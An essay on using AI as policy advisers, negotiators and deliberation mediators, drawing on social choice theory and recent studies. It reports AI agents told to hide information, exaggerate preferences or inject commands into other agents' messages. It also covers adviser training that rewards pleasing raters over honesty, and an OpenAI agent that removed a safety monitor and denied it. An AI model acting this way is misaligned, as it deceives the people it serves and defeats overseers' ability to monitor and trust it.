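The Coase theorem assumes that everyone affected can take part in the bargaining. The economist Randall Holcombe points out that in politics only a few people can bargain easily with one another. They make policy by trading among themselves, and everyone else lives with the results. A city's 200,000 households cannot all negotiate with the water sellers, but each could have an AI agent that knew how much the household valued clean water and negotiated on its behalf at almost no cost.

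Such agents would make bargaining easier, but they would not make it honest. An agent that served its household well might claim that the household hardly wanted the pipes, hoping that others would pay. If enough agents did this, their offers would total less than the 54 needed and the deal would fail, even though the households would gain 85 from the system.

In early experiments, AI agents both found deals and competed over them. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then conducted more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents tended to do better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a large share for themselves. Some entrants told their agents to conceal information, or to insert commands into their messages to manipulate the other side's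 AI.

The quality of an agent also affects how much its user gains. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models buy and sell consumer goods for their users. Different models got significantly different results in the same role, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. In a policy negotiation, people with weaker agents could end up bearing more of the burden of a deal that benefited everyone. If they foresaw this, they might refuse to let the agents negotiate.

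## Can an adviser say how much each person's interests should count?

When no policy pleases everyone, an adviser that recommends one has to decide how much each person's gain counts. Suppose policy X gives the rich 40 and the poor nothing, while policy Y gives the poor 10 and the rich nothing. If the poor could rely on the rich to hand over 15 afterward, both groups would prefer X, but nobody can enforce such a promise. Two advisers can agree about everything the policies would do and still recommend different ones. An adviser that counts both groups' gains equally recommends X, because 40 is more than 10. An adviser that counts gains to the poor five times as much recommends Y, because 5 × 10 is 50, which is more than 40.

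### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the game theorist John Harsanyi proved that anyone who accepts two conditions must rank policies by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W(a) = w₁ × U₁(a) + w₂ × U₂(a) + …

Here U₁(a) is the expected utility of policy *a* to person 1, and w₁ is the weight given to that person's utility. The first condition is that both the moral ranking and each person's own ranking follow expected utility theory. The second is that if a risky option is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, it is better overall.

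In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) use an example about fruit to explain the proof. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a utility scale from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. In this example, an apple is worth 0.8 to Ann and a strawberry is worth 0.6 to Bob. The moral scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas.

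In one coin toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each of them has an even chance of the better fruit in either toss, so the two tosses are equally good for both and therefore equally good overall. It follows that giving both of them the better fruit is worth exactly as much as giving it to Ann alone plus giving it to Bob alone.

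The weights come from a further judgment about how good it is for one person to have the best fruit and the other the worst. Ann's and Bob's preferences among fruits do not determine this judgment. Let *w* be the moral value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. An apple for Ann alone is then worth 0.8 × *w*, and a strawberry for Bob alone is worth 0.6 × (1 − *w*). If *w* is 0.5, it is better to give Ann the apple (0.40 against 0.30). If *w* is 0.4, it is better to give Bob the strawberry (0.36 against 0.32).

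Some philosophers reject the second condition for risky options. The toss that treats Ann and Bob alike never leaves just one of them with a coconut, and someone who cares about equality may think it better for that reason. But an adviser that accepts both conditions uses weights even if it refuses to state them. Harsanyi compared a rational policymaker, who acts as if some comparison between people were correct, to a rational person with too little evidence, who still acts as if some probability were correct. An adviser that recommends X acts as if a gain to the poor were worth at most four times the same gain to the rich.

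Equal weights seem the natural choice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that they require two outcomes to be equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. That principle puts everyone on the same utility scale, but it makes sense only if one person's well-being can be compared with another's.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that, even then, adding up utilities may not mean adding up well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with none have a total of about 3.2. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but total utility is higher when well-being is shared equally. So two advisers who both count everyone equally could still disagree about how much priority to give people who are badly off.

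### Measuring welfare

Utilitarians can reply that welfare is real, so a good enough adviser could measure it and compare it between people. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend they think would enjoy it most. He thought a person's utility depends on their circumstances and on traits that come from their genes, education and experience, and that the same psychological laws apply to everyone. Because we know these laws poorly, we make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. But a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless, and a superintelligent adviser would presumably make far fewer mistakes.

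This reply turns part of the weighting into a question of fact. Suppose the 40 and the 10 are sums of money, each rich person has 1,000, each poor person has 100, and a given percentage increase in wealth benefits everyone equally. X makes the rich 4% richer and Y makes the poor 10% richer, so Y does more good even though it hands out a quarter as much money. An adviser could test the assumption about percentages, which most people who favor X or Y have never done.

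However, the adviser would have to choose what to measure. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, favors counting the smallest increases in happiness that a person can perceive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that, on this method, someone who notices finer differences gains more welfare from the same improvement. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in poor health would be as good as one year in good health, which assumes that welfare adds up over time. A third method would infer pleasure from hormone levels or the firing of neurons, which assumes that the same physical change does as much for one person as for another. If the methods gave different results for X and Y, more data from each would not show which one measured what matters.

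Different moral theories require different comparisons between people. A utilitarian needs to know how much each person would gain. A follower of John Rawls, who judged a society by how well its worst-off members do, needs to know who is worst off. An adviser could answer both questions perfectly and still have to choose between the theories whenever the rich would gain more welfare from one policy than the poor would from another.

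### Dividing a budget by majority vote

Voting avoids the need to measure anyone's welfare, but it may not produce a stable answer. Suppose groups A, B and C divide a budget of 100 by majority rule, and each wants as much as it can get. Someone proposes (50, 50, 0), which leaves C with nothing. C offers A a better deal, (60, 0, 40), and they pass it. B then offers C (0, 45, 55), which both prefer. But A and B would rather return to (50, 50, 0), so the cycle can start again. An equal split would not last either, because any two groups can vote to take the third's share. Advice about the consequences can't help the groups settle on a division, since they already know what each would receive.

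If each group votes for whichever option gives it more, and the groups hold only two votes, the result depends on who sets the order.

| Who sets the order | First vote | Final vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | (50, 50, 0) beats (0, 45, 55) | (60, 0, 40) beats (50, 50, 0) |
| B | (0, 45, 55) beats (60, 0, 40) | (50, 50, 0) beats (0, 45, 55) |
| C | (60, 0, 40) beats (50, 50, 0) | (0, 45, 55) beats (60, 0, 40) |

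Each group can get its favorite of the three divisions. An adviser that predicted the votes and set their order could therefore pick the winner without changing anyone's mind.

Many decisions do not go around in circles like this. If a council is choosing the size of a water plant and each member prefers sizes closer to their own ideal, the middle member's ideal size beats every other size in a majority vote. Majority rule is least stable when the only question is who gets how much, because any majority can take from the people outside it.

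The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules have related problems. His theorem concerns rules that turn individuals' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow wanted such a rule to work whatever rankings people have, and to produce a group ranking that is complete and consistent, so that if it puts X above Y and Y above Z, it also puts X above Z. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group should too. And the group's ranking of X and Y should depend only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of Z. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all these conditions, meaning a rule under which the group prefers X to Y whenever one particular person does, whatever everyone else thinks.

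Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule uses only people's rankings, so the rule can't take into account that one person barely prefers X while another would be ruined by it. Arrow thought this was right because, in his view, "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*). Sen argued that a planner may be justified in using comparisons of welfare as well. An adviser that can compare people's welfare can add it up and get a consistent ranking with no dictator, so Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out. But people would then have to accept its way of comparing their welfare.

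### Goals with no common measure

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI can do this kind of weighing for a government. Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute responds to researchers who expect advanced AI to run bureaucracies by weighing trade-offs dispassionately. Farrell and Shalizi argue that optimization provides no objective way to choose between goals that have no common measure. During the Great Depression, for example, the Work Projects Administration, an American jobs program, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. In the Second World War, the War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones.

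In an invented example, plan 1 gives 100,000 people work this winter and raises next year's output by 2%. Plan 2 employs 60,000 and raises output by 5%, and plan 3 employs 50,000 and raises it by 4%. An optimizer can reject plan 3, because plan 2 is better in both respects. To choose between the other two, someone must decide whether an extra 3% of output is worth 40,000 winter jobs. Officials could ask a language model to balance the goals, but Farrell and Shalizi point out that there is no general way to measure or improve how well it does this.

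A utilitarian would say that jobs and output matter only for how they affect people's welfare. Anyone who accepts this can ask the adviser to convert both into welfare. Farrell and Shalizi's argument therefore depends on the disputed moral view that some goals can't be captured this way.

The argument also applies to human officials, who have no objective rate of exchange either. Farrell and Shalizi think officials cope by adjusting to one another and redefining their goals as they go, and they doubt that today's AI models or their near successors will do this better. A far more intelligent adviser might do better, but it still could not justify its choice between plans 1 and 2 by the forecasts alone. Their argument is therefore an objection to an adviser that claims to be neutral, but not to one that says which plan is better on each view of what winter jobs are worth.

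Even an adviser that only lays out the options must choose what to report about them. Farrell and Shalizi describe how grain merchants in 19th-century Chicago sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not need to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators could add just enough good grain to a poor batch to sell it at the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organize against a system that looked purely technical. An adviser that listed jobs and output but left out workers' health could similarly bias a decision without stating anything false.

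### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson tells his students that facts will not change their views on health policy. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) describes "futarchy", a form of government he proposed that separates facts from values. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, speculators bet on which policies would raise it, and a policy becomes law when the bets clearly indicate that it would.

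Suppose an asset will pay $1 for every point the welfare index reaches in ten years. People trade it in two markets before the government decides on a new tax. One market cancels all its trades if the tax fails, and the other cancels them if it passes. If the price is $72 in the first market and $70 in the second, traders expect the tax to raise the index by two points, so the tax becomes law.

Hanson thinks democracies fail mainly because they gather information badly, while markets gather it well. He cites evidence that betting markets predicted American presidential election results more accurately than major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons, and Hewlett-Packard's printer sales more accurately than the company's official forecasts in six of eight. He doesn't want experts in charge, or even in an official advisory role, because they might recommend what is good for themselves. Traders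 who skew their bets in this way lose money. A superintelligent adviser could take part as a trader, and the public would not need to trust its motives as long as others could bet against it.

Under futarchy, the choice of index determines how much each person's gains count. An index that counts everyone's gains equally would favor X, while one that counts poor people's gains five times as much would favor Y. Representatives voting on how much weight to give groups A, B and C could keep voting to replace one set of weights with another, as they did with the money. They might find it easier to agree on an index that will apply for decades, because nobody could be sure which policies it would favor.

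In *Futarchy*, a shorter statement of the idea, Hanson suggests that representatives could start with GDP and add measures of happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. He argues that we can tell prosperous, contented countries from poor and miserable ones, so a rough index should be good enough. That is plausible for policies that hurt nearly everyone, since almost any index would reject them, and he thinks governments often adopt such policies. A rough index is less helpful with X and Y, where the result depends on exactly how the index treats inequality. Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he wants to reform how democracy gathers information but not how it judges values. The economist Tyler Cowen has objected that values and beliefs do not separate so easily. Voters might, for instance, discover how much they value leisure only after the index is law, when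 they see how much income a policy would cost them.

### An adviser that weighs the groups itself

Plato, the budget bot that Brands imagines, would weigh people's interests as well as forecast outcomes. But Brands doesn't say how it should trade the number of people who hold a view against how deeply they hold it, such as when 90 people would mildly like a park and 10 desperately want a clinic. Because Plato would learn what people want partly from articles and speeches, it would also favor groups that publish a lot and sound upset.

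The committee's promise to accept or reject the whole budget would prevent endless counteroffers, but it would also let Plato set the agenda. If a rejected budget left all three groups with nothing, a majority would accept (50, 50, 0), (60, 0, 40) or (0, 45, 55), whichever Plato proposed. That budget would be best for the country only according to the weights Plato gave each group's interests.

### Principles that are fair to people who disagree

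In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that we should look for principles people could accept as fair while still disagreeing about morality, rather than for the one correct set of values. Even if an AI system helped us discover the true moral theory, he thinks evidence and reason probably would not persuade everyone to accept it. Building AI on that theory would then impose some people's values on others. He considers three ways to find fair principles.

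One way for an adviser to weigh people's interests is to start from what people with different outlooks already agree on, such as human rights. People who think life is sacred and people who want to reduce suffering can support the same rights. But the most widely accepted rights, such as the right not to be attacked, rule out few policies. Rights to food or health care would give an adviser more guidance, but fewer people accept them. Apparent agreement can also hide a dispute. A 2019 review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI found that they were converging on principles such as fairness. People who endorse fairness may still disagree about whether it covers only procedures or also who gains and who loses.

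Another way is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel tentatively suggests that they would oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out, and might insist that AI help the worst-off most. Harsanyi used a similar device, an observer with an equal chance of being anyone, but reached a different conclusion. With one rich person, one poor person and gains measured in utility, this observer expects to gain 20 from X and 5 from Y, and so chooses X. Rawls thought people behind the veil should not rely on such probabilities and should protect themselves against the worst position, which favors Y if the poor person is worse off either way. Two people can therefore both reason from behind a veil and recommend opposite policies.

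The third way is to let people discuss the principles and vote on them. Gabriel recognizes that this may bring back the paradoxes of voting. But a vote can make a decision legitimate, because people have endorsed the principles themselves rather than just been told that they are justified.

### Being right and being in charge

The American philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right does not by itself give anyone the authority to rule. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which decisions are better. But his reply to an expert who claims power on that basis is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor may know what you should eat and still have no right to make you eat it.

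Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that all reasonable points of view can accept. People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, so rule by experts fails this test. He thinks democracy passes it because democracy does not rank some citizens above others and tends to make better decisions than a random choice would.

Estlund's objection does not apply directly to an adviser that only makes recommendations, because it has no authority over anyone. The objection would start to apply if officials had to follow every recommendation. Even then, if the adviser had a strong public record, people might have no reasonable ground for rejecting its forecasts. They would have better grounds for rejecting the weights it gives to people's interests, since accurate predictions do not show that the interests of the poor should count five times as much.

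Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, makes the opposing case in *Against Democracy* (2016). He grants Estlund that knowledge does not confer authority but argues that incompetence can take it away. If jurors ignored the evidence or did not understand it, it would be wrong to enforce their verdict on the defendant. Like jurors, voters impose their decisions on people who can't opt out, so Brennan thinks everyone has a right to competent decisions. He suggests experimenting with epistocracy, in which people who know more have more political power.

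One of his proposals resembles consulting a superintelligent adviser. Everyone would vote, take a short test of political knowledge and report characteristics such as income and race. Statisticians would then estimate what the same public would have chosen if it had been fully informed, and the government would do that. A superintelligent adviser could make a much better estimate, but the method would still need a rule for combining the informed preferences. Even if groups A, B and C were perfectly informed about the budget, their votes would still produce the same cycle.

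An adviser available to everyone would also weaken Brennan's argument for giving ignorant voters less power. He argues that they harm others, and voters who consulted a good adviser would be less ignorant. If many refused to consult it, his complaint against them would be stronger, since they would have no excuse for their ignorance. Estlund's question would still remain, because people who refuse good advice have not agreed to obey it.

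### An AI mediator

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine. In small groups, usually of five, British adults privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the highest-ranked statements. Members ranked these statements and criticized the winner, and the system then wrote revised versions.

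Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants with some training and a bonus for winning, not professionals. The discussions also changed people's positions. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of a group on one side of an issue and the percentage on the other. This gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not increase in groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

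Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much weight the machine gave to minorities. People in the minority made up 29% of the average divided group, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, their weight rose to 0.36. Yet group members were more likely to move toward the majority's position than away from it.

In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the number of prisoners and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. Views on Brexit, which were probably more entrenched, didn't change. The assembly had no expert testimony and the machine did not check facts, so a more knowledgeable adviser might have had a larger effect. But people were agreeing on a statement that could mention both sides' concerns, not dividing a budget,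 where the same money can't go to both.

The machine's designers had to choose how to combine people's preferences. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that an earlier version could either count everyone's predicted approval equally or consider only the person who disagreed most. Suppose four people rate statement 1 at 6 out of 10 and statement 2 at 5, while a fifth rates statement 1 at 3 and statement 2 at 5. Statement 1 wins on total approval, 27 to 25, but statement 2 wins if only the least satisfied person counts, because its lowest rating is 5 and statement 1's is 3.

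Adding up ratings also rewards exaggeration. If the fifth person claims to rate the statements at 0 and 10, statement 2 wins by 30 to 24. That lie would not change the result under the Habermas Machine, which uses rankings, because four people would still prefer statement 1. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more possible winners, any voting rule without a dictator or an element of chance sometimes gives someone a reason to misreport their ranking.

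According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), one critic argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that a machine built to maximize agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together.

### AI agents that speak for people

An AI mediator can read a thousand opinions, but people still have to write them and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this demand on people's attention as the main obstacle to larger discussions, and proposes AI representatives to deliberate on their behalf.

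*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) reported a large test of such representatives. Each agent interviewed the person it represented and then joined a group discussion, while another AI drafted and revised the policy. At first the agents represented simulated people and discussed rules for governing swarms of AI agents, but they agreed so readily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. To create real disagreement, the researchers had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another.

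They then ran 5,947 budget discussions and randomly varied the agents' instructions. They measured a person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that person wanted. For example, if someone wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities and the group chose 25 for each, the match was 80%.

Agents gained influence for the people they represented when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Telling them to rely more on logic than on personal stories made no detectable difference. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those based on Mistral Large had the least. These advantages are unrelated to how much a person's interests should count.

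Some agents also had instructions to give exaggerated numbers for their principals' preferences. They had more influence than agents that gave no numbers, but less than agents that gave the true ones. The result may not hold if people learn which exaggerations work, or if everyone's agent exaggerates at once. These agents also followed fixed instructions, while a superintelligent agent could look for the most effective lie.

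Anthis and colleagues also had 746 Americans try three ways of setting a budget for AI safety. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave an average of 7.6 to taking part themselves in a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 to having an agent speak for them, and 6.1 to giving their views to an AI that wrote the policy alone. They rated the first two about equally fair. The others in these discussions were all simulated, and the budgets did not affect anyone's life, so the ratings do not measure how people would react to losing real money.

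Participants with less cooperative agents were more in favor of having an agent represent them, while one with a milder agent complained that it had been "steamrolled". If people prefer assertive agents and those agents get better results, everyone has a reason to choose one. Discussions could then become more hostile without anyone gaining an advantage. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but they have not tested this.

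Whoever organizes such a discussion must also decide whom the agents represent. If each household and each water seller in Fukuyama's city had an agent, the households would have 200,000 agents and the sellers a few dozen. If each group had one agent instead, the sellers would have as much say as all the households together.

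## Whose interests would an AI adviser serve?

An AI agent that spoke for a household in Fukuyama's city would run on a model that a company built and could change at any time. In his Free Systems essay, Andrew Hall imagines a citizen who tells an AI agent to file a complaint against the company that makes its model. The agent might file it, soften it or find reasons to wait, and the citizen might not be able to tell whether the agent was protecting the company.

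The state and the public also have an interest in what the agent does, because the state regulates the company and the public is affected by the policies that AI systems recommend to officials. A badly trained system might also pursue goals that nobody meant to give it.

### The user

The economist Anton Korinek and the researcher Avital Balwit distinguished two kinds of alignment in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). A system with direct alignment pursues its operator's goals, while one with social alignment also takes account of everyone else it affects.

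In the water example, a directly aligned adviser would help the private sellers stop the project, and would recommend any sure way to do so that cost less than the 31.5 they expect to lose. A socially aligned adviser would also consider the 85 that households expect to gain. It might refuse to help block the pipes and offer to negotiate a payment for the sellers instead.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar choice for politicians' advisers in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. An adviser could readily help a politician pursue narrow self-interest, or it could refuse and advise only on goals that benefit society. The second kind requires someone to decide which requests are narrowly selfish. A politician who asks how to win more farmers' votes may want to stay in office, to serve farmers better, or both. A politician who was refused might also switch to a competitor's more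 obliging adviser, unless every company followed the same rule.

MacAskill and Moorhouse hope the rules that companies write for today's models will set norms for superintelligent advisers, and they want those rules to settle hard cases in advance. For example, if an AI must obey both the US Constitution and the president, the rules should set how confident it must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

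An adviser that serves its users well still doesn't help people who can't use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it an open question whether superintelligent advice will reach only the heads of AI companies, influential people in one country, or almost everyone. If only a small group had it, other people would struggle to hold that group accountable. AI companies already have models that the public cannot use. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills 2026, for the news site Axios) reports that some employees consider these models too powerful ever to release. Governments can also restrict their own access. As of 2025, British and American civil servants who worked on sensitive matters could not easily use the best public models, so a lobbyist might have had better advice than the official they were lobbying.

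### The company that trains the model

A company's easiest way to influence advice is the system message, a set of instructions the model receives before the user types anything and which the user normally doesn't see. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system message included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said an employee had added it without approval. This one sentence could affect Grok's answers to every user, and adding it did not require retraining the model.

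OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it has committed never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. It also says it aims to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or time spent in the app.

The promise about system messages covers only OpenAI's own products. A political party or a drug company could build an app on the same model and write its own instructions. OpenAI lets developers steer a model's tone and even its point of view, within safety limits. Users who can't see the instructions may not know that a developer has steered the model.

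Hall compares AI with the printing press, which also spread knowledge but was much less centralized. Many towns had presses, and nobody could rewrite a book after selling it, whereas an AI company can alter a model that millions of people use. Hall wants AI agents to owe their users something like a trustee's duty of loyalty, with technical safeguards that would make any breach detectable.

### Political slant

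Slant can also come from training, where it is harder to find than in a written instruction. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans judge responses from 24 language models to 30 political prompts. Across about 180,000 assessments, people, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

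This method measures what Americans perceive, so it would count even a wrong answer as neutral if it seemed moderate to them. The researchers limited this problem by choosing topics that mostly involve values and that facts alone cannot settle. Companies have since replaced many of the models they tested, and because a short instruction changed the results, a measurement of one version may not apply to the next.

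The sources an AI model can access also affect its advice. Hall reports that AI models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters in Japan, apparently because the models could access much of the party's website but very little from established newspapers or other parties. This could happen without anyone at an AI company favoring the Communists. A newspaper has financial reasons to stop AI companies from using its articles for free, while a party wants everyone to read its website. Researchers could test Hall's explanation by giving the models equal amounts of material from each party and checking whether the advice changed.

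People who draft proposals may also be able to influence the advice. In an experiment with shareholder votes, Hall found that AI could reproduce professional advisers' recommendations quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily reversed its advice. If the same is true of referendums, both the council and the water workers' union will want to write the question. "Should the city modernize its water supply?" and "Should the city raise bills to replace its pipes?" could describe the same plan. However, a voter who asked follow-up questions might get steadier advice than Hall's experiment suggests.

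### The state

Governments can use the law to influence what an adviser recommends. Since 2023, China has required AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, a July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, so officials must judge what counts as neutral.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe prominent figures from recent history in English and in Chinese, then measured how favorable the descriptions were. Western and non-Western models differed in how favorably they described major figures in geopolitical conflicts. The same model could also describe a person more favorably in one language than in the other, so citizens of a bilingual country might get different advice from the same adviser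 depending on the language they used.

The study does not establish what caused these differences. Laws, companies' choices and the texts available in each language could all contribute. A model's assessment of a foreign leader may be a poor guide to how it would advise a city on water prices.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman describes how a state's influence over AI could reinforce itself. Suppose Iran's ruling clerics notice that some AI systems weaken people's faith and others strengthen it, so they promote and use the ones that strengthen it. Officials then compete to appear the most devout, and the people who choose the next system have already been taking advice from the last one. Shulman proposes that companies in freer countries refuse to supply models for this purpose, but recognizes that a regime could still use advanced models that anyone can download.

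### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Two leading AI companies have published detailed accounts of whom their models should serve. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution as more concerned with character and virtue.

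| Question | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions come first? | OpenAI's, then developers', then users' | Usually Anthropic's, then those of businesses that deploy Claude, then users' |
| What does the model owe people outside the conversation? | To avoid foreseeable harm and consider their circumstances | To weigh harm to them and treat them honestly, without representing their interests |
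| How should it handle contested politics? | Objectively by default, though it can take a side when asked | With balanced information, usually without volunteering its own opinion |

Both approaches are close to direct alignment with limits on harm. OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but it doesn't want models to pursue that goal on their own. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be judging moral questions for everyone. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without asking for an ethical justification. By the same reasoning, the model would presumably help a politician plan a popular but wasteful tax cut.

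The new Model Spec also tells models not to decide privately what someone "really" wants or what society should choose in the future. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Yudkowsky's proposed superintelligence, by contrast, would act on such predictions. OpenAI says it keeps written rules because "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics.

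Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. MacAskill and Moorhouse want rules like this because such refusals would make it harder for a small group to seize power. The rule would do little about ordinary political conflict, since seeking votes or lobbying a council is usually legitimate. The same model could help both the sellers and the households.

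These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec. Hall calls such documents memos from enlightened leaders, because the company writes the rules, interprets them, enforces them and can change them the next day. In October, for example, OpenAI changed a rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions so that users can now override it. The practical effect may be small, but nobody outside OpenAI could veto the change.

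### The public

OpenAI invites public comments on the Model Spec and says they have led to many changes, but its own staff approve the final text. Hall wants something more binding, such as a constitutional convention where companies, researchers, civic groups and governments would negotiate limits on AI companies' power. A company might hesitate to accept limits that its competitors didn't share, so it could promise to let outsiders review and even halt its decisions once its competitors agreed to the same.

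Hall doubts that companies currently have enough reason to do this. Governments may not follow through on threats to regulate, customers may not reward a company for accepting limits, and people who express concern in polls often don't organize. He also warns about leaving the work to AI delegates. When he asked a group of AI agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they accomplished almost nothing.

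### An adviser with goals of its own

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. One worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so models may learn to get high scores without helping.

Policy advice is especially hard to grade. Suppose a company trains an adviser on people's ratings of its reports. Raters give 6 out of 10 to an honest report that puts a new tax's chance of success at 55%, and 8 to a confident report that promises success. Training then makes confident reports more common. The tax's real effects take ten years to appear, so they never affect the ratings, and the company may end up with an adviser that is good at pleasing raters instead of one that gives good advice.

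An AI adviser might merely flatter the people it advises. A more dangerous one might conceal its mistakes or recommend policies that made people more dependent on it. According to Constantin, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that an AI agent at the company had removed a safety monitor and later denied it. The incident does not show that the agent had a lasting goal, but an adviser that behaved this way would be very hard to trust.

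An agent's values can also shift while it works. Hall and his colleagues found that AI agents adopted the persona of an aggrieved Marxist more often when they had repetitive, grinding tasks. Hall worries that an agent may start with its user's values and lose them along the way, though he does not think the agents were conscious or rebelling. A household's agent that spent months reading council minutes might end up supporting policies the household opposed.

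A company that deliberately slants its adviser knows what it has done, and an employee can reveal it. If training accidentally gives the adviser a bad goal, perhaps nobody knows about it. Every copy of the model could also share that goal, including copies advising opposing sides.

### Choosing an adviser that agrees with you

Users can also choose a less honest adviser because it tells them what they want to hear. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that in a competitive market, people will prefer honest and reliable models. But they also observe that officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, yet choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity. An official who chose an AI in the same way would get a much more intelligent adviser that was still loyal rather than impartial.

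Shulman worries about this too, especially among people who want an AI to protect their faith or ideology. An AI companion present all day could influence which news and arguments they encounter. Shulman expects one of its first steps would be to get them to stop thinking about how it was set up.

Shulman nonetheless has several reasons to expect truth to win. An adviser built to protect a dogma would have to reason well about whether a program will run or a faucet will work, but badly about anything near the dogma, and some users would notice the inconsistency. People who like newspapers that flatter their views also want accuracy and rigor, so clear evidence of which advisers are honest would draw some of them away from the dishonest ones. Political leaders need policies that work, and may lose power if their advisers mislead them. Shulman also expects AI to put vastly more effort into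 answering difficult questions, and past research has produced answers such as the germ theory of disease.

These reasons are strongest where a false belief harms the person who holds it. A user who gets bad advice about a faucet ends up with a leak, but one who gets bad advice about a tariff casts one mistaken vote, which almost certainly changes nothing, and may never find out that the advice was wrong. A president has more reason than a voter to want the truth about the tariff, but may still prefer that voters don't hear it.

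### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Who controls an adviser matters even more if the adviser starts to make decisions. AI leaders argued publicly about this in November 2026. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that people should drive less if statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Likewise, they say, refusing to hand over control could be irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters better than any person.

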